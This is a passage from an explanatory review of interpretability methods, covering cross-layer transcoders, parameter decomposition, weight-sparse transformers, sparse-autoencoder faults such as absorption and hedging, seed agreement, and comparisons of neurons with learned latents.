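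The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A common version penalizes each active latent by the combined length of all its decoder directions. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate latents that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 4. Extending an active latent to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new latent there, even if the model does the work in two stages.

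The evidence from real language models is weaker. Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, completes a well-known sentence in the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Cross-layer latents suggested that the model had simply memorised the sentence. Per-layer latents suggested that it combined memory with a general mechanism for continuing lists of present-tense verbs. Turning down the latents for this mechanism changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This supports the second account, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the two kinds of transcoder came from different teams and so differed in more than their connections. A lookup table is also much easier to build for the toy network's 16 inputs than for language. The toy network proves that cross-layer graphs can leave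 out real steps, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Splitting up the weights

A graph of latents can be misleading partly because the latents belong to a substitute for the model. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the model's own weights. It writes them as a sum,

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ,

and looks for simple components of which only a few matter on any one input.

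In the earlier example of cats and cars, four weights connect the two properties to neurons P and Q. If we split the weights by neuron, the network needs both components to process a picture of a cat, because both neurons respond to cats. If we split them by property, one component holds the weights for cats and the other those for cars. The network then needs only the cat component for a picture of a cat, and removing the car component doesn't change the output.

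Real networks have no labelled properties, so training has to find the split. In a later version of the method, each component is a matrix that reads along one direction and writes along another. A small separate network assigns each component an importance between 0 and 1 on every input. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay the same. If a component has an importance of 0, scaling it by any number from 0 to 1 must therefore leave the output unchanged. Training also penalises high importance, so that as few components as possible count as necessary.

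The random strengths expose components whose contributions cancel out. Suppose three components contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the total at 5, so a method that only tests removing both completely could declare them irrelevant, even though removing just one would change the total to 2 or 8. The method's developers have since switched to strengths chosen to do as much damage as possible.

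Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition and computations spread over multiple layers. In one of their test cases, the 50-neuron network with the accidentally mixed features, the right decomposition is less clear. The first version of the method was hard to scale. Later versions can handle larger networks, and researchers have begun applying them to language models, but the components can be checked against a known answer only in toy networks.

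The approach has a better claim than SAEs to describe mechanisms, because its components add up to the actual weights and training tests the effect of removing them. It still needs a definition of simplicity, and a different definition could divide the weights differently. If each component reads and writes along one direction, the analysis again relies on single directions, though at a lower level. When a mechanism needs several such components, researchers have to decide which ones belong together, as they do with SAE latents that tile a curve.

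### Training models with fewer connections

All these methods analyse a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

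Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The parts were neurons, attention channels and the places where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training task.

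A circuit with only 12 parts and 9 connections determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the text should close. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections, so most of their connections lie outside this circuit. Some circuit parts also respond to other things in the wider training data.

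This result favours neurons as units, but only in models trained to have readable neurons, as the SoLU models were. For a model of a given size, sparser weights made it more interpretable but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

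Researchers have tried to explain an existing model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every stage. The results are preliminary. A bridge has an encoder and a decoder much like an SAE's, so researchers must still show that the sparse model computes the answer in the same way as the original.

A replication on English short stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but it also cast doubt on the circuits by showing that the search can produce them for tasks the model does not perform. One test used a nonsense task, in which the model was supposed to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

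Some parts also responded to different things when the search removed the rest of the network. One responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of such sentences right.

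The replication set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing them gave smaller circuits, but may also have made the circuits less faithful. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to the sparse training. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's parts from the full model badly damages the model's performance on the task, but a part can be necessary without doing what it appears to do in the circuit.

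A better test is whether a circuit predicts something unexpected about the full model. One circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. Gao and colleagues gave the full model longer lists, and it made this mistake.

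## Do sparse autoencoders find one definite set of features?

If a layer has one definite set of features, a good sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find the same set whatever its size and random starting point. Such a set would be canonical, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. Leask and colleagues say the hope that a large enough dictionary would find this set goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity*. A more basic worry is that an SAE might produce tidy latents from almost anything.

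### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They asked whether the extra latents in a larger dictionary are just finer versions of those in a smaller one or contain information the smaller one misses.

Leask and colleagues' method, stitching, works because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent. Researchers can copy a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and see how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent contributes something new, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent. The smaller SAE already represented the same information, so the combined SAE adds it twice. For example, if a direction is present with strength 5 and the smaller SAE already adds 5 along it, a copied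 latent that adds another 5 raises the squared error from 0 to 25. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE but should not be added alongside them.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted the latents by the cosine similarity between each one's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary. On GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it. The division is approximate, because they chose this cut-off after exploring the data and used 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

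Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of about 0.3. Squared error is higher when this latent is active than when it is not, by 0.59 for the smaller SAE but only 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary therefore seems to lose information about this phrase.

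Leask and colleagues moved from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 in four stages, adding novel latents and then swapping groups of related ones. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average, so each smaller dictionary was incomplete, missing information that the next one captured. The result doesn't show whether new latents would stop appearing at some much larger size.

### Taking the Einstein latent apart

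Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. Optimising for sparsity favours the nine, although a "blue square" latent adds no information to "blue" and "square".

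To look for combinations in real dictionaries, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It learned to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

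These breakdowns are usually informative. A language model given descriptions of one latent's meta-latents picked the description of that latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which supports the idea that large SAEs partly recombine the latents of small ones.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Two directions can also overlap because their concepts are related, without the model computing one from the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that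 latents are not geometrically independent, but weaker evidence that the model processes "Einstein" as a combination.

### Splitting and absorption

The best-known effect of dictionary size is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues found that their base64 latent split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a Gemma dictionary had separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lower-case l. They don't consider the split a fault in itself, because both latents are easy to find and some tasks need the distinction.

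Absorption is more misleading. A general latent appears to represent a property but is inactive in some cases where the property is present, because a more specific latent represents the property there instead. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might be active on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent.

The sparsity objective rewards this. Suppose the first of two coordinates represents "starts with S" and the second represents the word "short". Then "sun" has activations (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1).

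| | Intended latents | Latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent A, "starts with S" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent B, "short" | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations on "sun" | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| Activations on "short" | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error on both words | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the words perfectly, but for "short" the second uses one latent instead of two and has a lower L1 penalty. An ordinary encoder can implement the second solution. Latent A computes the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short", and latent B computes 1.41 times the second coordinate.

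This works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If it did, latent B would wrongly add an S component, and the reconstruction error would rise. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair, even though it had enough latents for every feature.

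They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, latent 6510 identified tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". Latent 1085 was active on variants of that word. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

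Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. But all of these tests used first letters, and thousands of words share each letter. We can't infer from them how often a latent for something like deception fails to activate when it should, but a researcher using such a latent as a detector would get no warning of these failures.

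### Hedging and the trade-off with width

Making the dictionary smaller leads to a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to give a feature its own, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of correlated features.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for a general feature G but none for a specific feature H, which is present in a fifth of the cases of G. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If the latent's output contains only G, the squared error is 1 whenever H is present, so it averages 0.2 over the cases of G. If the output is always G plus 0.2 of H, the error is 0.64 when H is present and 0.04 when it is absent, which averages 0.16. The mixed latent has a lower error, although it represents neither feature cleanly. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing,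 because the latent is active on the same inputs either way.

When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data like this, the latent's overlap with H was about a quarter of its overlap with G. If G and H tended not to occur together, the latent instead included a negative amount of H.

Hedging in language models was measured by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been carrying parts of the missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents can represent them. In one trial, a single added latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer but still present at 65,536, the largest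 size tested.

| Fault | What goes wrong | More common when | Possible remedy | Price of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | several narrow latents replace a general one | the dictionary is wide or very sparse | a smaller dictionary | more hedging and more missing features |
| Absorption | a general latent is inactive where a specific one is active | the dictionary is wide or very sparse | nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries | more hedging |
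| Hedging | a latent includes part of a correlated feature | the dictionary is narrow | a larger dictionary | more splitting and absorption |

Allowing more latents to be active on each token also reduces absorption. But in the first-letter tests, latents in these SAEs were more often active on words that did not start with the relevant letter.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their inner dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, so a gap in a general latent increases the reconstruction error. But the inner dictionaries are narrow and therefore hedge. The two faults push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel them out by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary three-quarters of the weight of the next larger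 one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, but not all. The researchers expect some of both faults to remain because one setting cannot balance every pair of features.

### Agreement between training runs

An imperfect dictionary could still be repeatable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested repeatability by training two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs differed only in their random seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

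Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

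By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. A larger pair on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so the shared latents are not coincidences. The similarities also formed two distinct groups, which makes the 0.7 cut-off less arbitrary.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many of these "orphans" were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on the detection test. Its closest available partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words,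 often in non-English text. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable latents.

Agreement also depended on how the SAEs were trained. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which helps explain why they found that over 90% of latents recurred on GPT-2.

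One-to-one matching probably understates how much information two dictionaries share. If one has a latent for the letter L and the other has separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L, at least one latent will have no partner, even though both dictionaries cover the same tokens. Similarly, two SAEs could divide a circular feature at different points. These possibilities weaken the claim that different runs find different information, but they do not support the view that the latents are a definite set of units.

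Researchers have tried to make separate training runs learn the same features. Brzozowski and Chung think their aligned training helps because the encoder and decoder can no longer vary separately. The gain appeared early in training and required almost no extra computation. They note that Marks and colleagues had trained two SAEs in parallel and penalised differences between them, which doubles the computation. Brzozowski and Chung also dispute the stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, which they attribute to the runs sharing the same starting point.

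Paulo and Belrose have a similar doubt about a study that matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, because the SAEs it used all started from the same seed. Agreement between runs is evidence for a definite set of features only if the runs could have produced different features. A constraint that narrows the possible solutions can make dictionaries more consistent without making them more accurate.

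### SAEs on untrained transformers

Even perfect agreement could reflect the text or the method rather than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had the weights from before training began. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

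A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored with the fuzzing test on marked tokens. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores and were similar on several measures of reconstruction. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower, so the problem varies with model size.

A further control suggests that the structure comes from the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model starts from. The researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the other random models, a word such as "cat" has the same embedding every time, so the activations still carry information about which word is in the input. Most words are rare, which makes this information sparse and easy for an SAE to find. The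 latents then accurately describe the input but give no information about learned computation. Bricken and colleagues had also found many latents for single tokens in the shuffled one-layer model they used as a control.

Trained models did differ from random ones in how widely a latent's activity spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity is on one token type and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was usually lower and did not increase with depth in the same way. High entropy alone is not evidence of learning, because the latents in the noise control had high entropy too. A better sign is a latent that is active on many different tokens and still has a description that predicts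 when it is active.

These results are about language and may not apply to other data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess need not be rare, so the input isn't already sparse in the way language is.

### Random dictionaries on trained transformers

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the control by keeping the model trained and making parts of the SAE random. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs with the right number of latents and the right sparsity on artificial activations, which were built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time.

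When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions.

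This test is demanding. The compressed sensing rule, *k* log(*d*/*k*), gives a requirement of about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, so the artificial layer had few to spare. A language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions and may be easier in this respect, although its features are correlated, unlike the artificial ones.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The first had fixed random decoder directions and a trained encoder. The second had fixed random encoder directions and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

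The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAE on most measures. With BatchTopK, its average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It did as well or better on a test of whether researchers can edit one fact about a subject while preserving others. But its latents were far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of 0.02, so the soft-frozen latents could still turn substantially towards real features.

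The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and trained SAEs clearly did better than these on every test except probing. At the same sparsity, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for random decoder directions and 60% for random encoder directions. On the editing test, BatchTopK scored about 0.72 to 0.74 when trained and about 0.6 with either part frozen. The probing test uses the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a text's language, and in one comparison random decoder directions matched the trained SAE at 0.70. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will predict almost any common concept.

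Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs, which seems right. The soft-frozen experiment may also help explain the disagreement between seeds. They had noticed that decoder directions often stay near their starting points while the loss falls quickly. If so, many latents will depend on where they started.

### Controlling for false discoveries

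The probing result is an example of a general problem with testing many latents at once. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses it with knockoffs, a method from statistics. For each latent, the method creates an artificial variable that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives both the latents and their knockoffs. If *β* is a latent's weight in the classifier and *β′* is its knockoff's weight, the latent's score is

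*W* = |*β*| − |*β′*|.

For an irrelevant latent, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, the method finds the smallest cut-off *t* for which

(1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) ÷ (number of latents with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1.

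Enkhbayar applied this method to film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative, using the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 of the 512, and about 13 or fewer of those should be false discoveries on average.

Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other three-quarters as noise or spurious correlations. The method may fail to select a latent because its signal is weak or because other latents carry the same information. A latent unrelated to sentiment could still be a good latent for legal citations. The guarantee also depends on a good model of the latents' distribution, and the study used a bell curve, which is a poor fit for activations that are never negative and often zero. Knockoffs are useful for deciding which latents are relevant to a labelled task, but they cannot determine which latents correspond to features of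 the model.

### What survives without a unique dictionary

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these findings and choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a useful way of dividing activations into categories, which other dictionaries might divide further. On this view, "starts with L" and its upper-case and lower-case versions are all valid features.

This is a good answer to splitting, but it does not work for absorption or hedging, which are errors that the training objective rewards. A feature for "starts with S, except for *short* and a few other words" is not a coarser or finer description of anything, and neither is a general feature with a fifth of a specific one mixed in.

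Defenders can also point out that some latents recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents active most often in one SAE tended to appear in all the others, while the rarest tended to appear in none. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial data, where common features were much easier to recover. So there may be a stable core of common latents and a more arbitrary set of rare ones. But the evidence is not entirely consistent, because Paulo and Belrose also report that many orphans were active more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs.

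The most persuasive reply is that a dictionary need not be unique to be useful, but this is more convincing for some uses than others. If a researcher finds a latent that tracks some property and tests its effect on the output, it matters little that another run would have produced a different dictionary. Some researchers, however, hoped to list every feature in a model and so establish, for example, that it will never lie. That requires a complete list, and a latent's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature.

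## Do neurons or learned features better match what the model computes?

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is incomplete, its reconstruction omits whatever the latents miss on every token. An MLP's neurons leave no such gap, because the MLP's output depends only on them. Researchers who prefer latents therefore have to show either that the missing part is unimportant or that latents match the model's computation closely enough to make up for it.

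### What a reconstruction leaves out

To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report the result as the share of the loss recovered:

(loss with the layer ablated − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the layer ablated − original loss).

The recovered share of the loss can make the damage look smaller than it is. Suppose the original loss is 2, ablating the layer raises it to 10, and using the reconstruction instead raises it to 2.4. The recovered share is 95%, but the rise of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability a third lower than before.

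In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error (the activation vector minus its reconstruction). For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. It would have explained almost none if the errors were random noise.

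An SAE's error is linearly predictable from the activations when the SAE consistently misses part of the space. For example, if an SAE reconstructs the first of two coordinates perfectly and ignores the second, its error is always (0, *x*₂). Features that have no latent yet would produce errors like this, and the predictable part did shrink as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size across a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active latents was fixed, so larger dictionaries alone may never remove it.

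Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about 5 points lower for interpretability. These differences are small, so it remains unclear what the unpredictable part consists of.

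Both parts of the error harm the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Smaller and larger SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. On those tokens, an explanation based on latents will miss more than the average error suggests.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

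A fairer way to compare neurons and latents is to count how many of each are needed to account for the same behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, in a peer-reviewed paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should give "are" a higher score than "is". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb. For instance, the verb after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does", although the nearest noun is plural.

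The procedure was the same for every kind of unit.

1. Using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, estimate each unit's effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores.
2. Keep the *k* units with the largest effects as the circuit, and set all the other units to their average activation.
3. Run the model on 40 new pairs and measure how much of the score difference is left.

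Let *m*(*M*) be the average difference in the full model, *m*(∅) the difference with every unit at its average, and *m*(*C*) the difference when only the circuit works normally. Then

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) ÷ (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)).

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units at their averages and all the others working normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone produces 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model alone produces 1.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. Completeness is necessary because a model may have backup units that could do the same job, and a circuit that omits them would be an incomplete explanation.

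Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which earlier studies had used to represent neurons. This is most likely because the nonlinearity makes the activations a privileged basis. If one neuron is active when the subject is plural, this signal is a single number in the MLP activations, but the MLP's last matrix spreads it over thousands of entries of the output. A circuit made of output entries has to keep a large share of them to preserve the signal. Much of the apparent advantage of SAE latents in earlier circuit studies therefore came from a poor choice of baseline.

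A smaller gap remained, and Arora and colleagues closed it by changing how they estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. These gradients can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation because it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. For example, SiLU(*g*) equals *g* times a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *g*, and RelP holds that number at its value on the current text. It also holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.

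RelP also needs a rule for the product in a gated MLP. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits 6 to each, for a total of 12, so RelP halves both credits to make them add up to 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neurons now did as well as SAE latents. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so the circuit used about one in 2,300 of them. RelP's approximations can't have inflated this result, because they only affect which units enter the circuit, and the final measurements use the original model.

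If anything, the comparison gave the latents an advantage, because their circuits could include an SAE's error, which contains everything the dictionary missed, as a single unit. However, setting MLP neurons to their averages leaves the attention layers running, whereas doing the same to residual-stream latents affects everything that passes through the layer. The fairest comparison is therefore between neurons and latents trained on MLP outputs.

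The task is also narrow. The model chooses between two forms of a verb in short sentences built from four templates. Subject-verb agreement matters in almost every English sentence, so a model may have dedicated neurons for it but not for rarer skills.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 important neurons on this question. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

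These effects are good evidence that the neurons have something to do with the steps the researchers assigned to them. But this explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, chosen by hand because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons and latents account for a behaviour equally well, some of them may be the same units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built circuits from both for the same model and noticed that many transcoder latents had a counterpart neuron that was active on similar text, promoted similar tokens and had similar connections.

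To compare the two systematically, they had to give each gated neuron a single input direction. Such a neuron has two weighted sums of the input, *g* and *u*, and when *g* is large its activation is close to *g* × *u*. This product can be written as

*gu* = ¼(*u* + *g*)² − ¼(*u* − *g*)².

The neuron is therefore most positive when the input lies along the sum of its two sets of weights, and most negative when it lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these positive and negative cases as separate units, each with its own input direction. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder row is similar to one of these input directions and its decoder column is similar to the same neuron's output direction. The cut-off for both is usually a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions in a space this large have a similarity of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders,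 the matched latents formed a distinct cluster, so the cut-off is not arbitrary.

Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, matched latents typically accounted for about half of all latent activity in late layers. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as other latents. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of activity rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Their share of the dictionary rose from 6% to 37%, partly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same size.

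A transcoder is trained only on the MLP's inputs and outputs, so it gets no direct information about individual neurons. Its latents often match neurons anyway, which is good evidence that neurons are efficient units for reproducing what the layer does. This is weaker evidence that the neurons have clear meanings, because copying a strongly active neuron lowers the transcoder's error whether or not a person can understand that neuron. Matched latents are active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they seem to copy the strong activations and leave out the weak ones.

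The remaining latents could still reflect the MLP's computation in another way, such as by combining several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, a matrix of how much a slight change in each input would change each output of the MLP. Two functions can have similar values but different slopes, so a transcoder can predict the MLP's output well and still be wrong about which inputs would alter it. This matters for circuits, which are supposed to show what depends on what.

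A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active latent, so the contribution of each group of latents can be calculated separately. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The matched latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the unmatched latents alone reached only about 0.05. Keeping only the most active neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder across the late layers.

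The test favours latents that resemble neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms from its neurons. But a latent that correctly combined a few neurons should also have scored well, and few seem to have. The test covers only very small changes to the input, and the researchers did not check whether the other latents predict the effects of larger interventions. A similarity of 0.3 is also low, so even the matched latents describe the layer's slopes poorly.

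### Which latents return after retraining

Many of the latents an SAE learns don't appear in SAEs trained from other seeds, so Shabalin and Piotrowski checked which transcoder latents are repeatable. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run.

| Latents in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Matched to a neuron | Not matched to a neuron |
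|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
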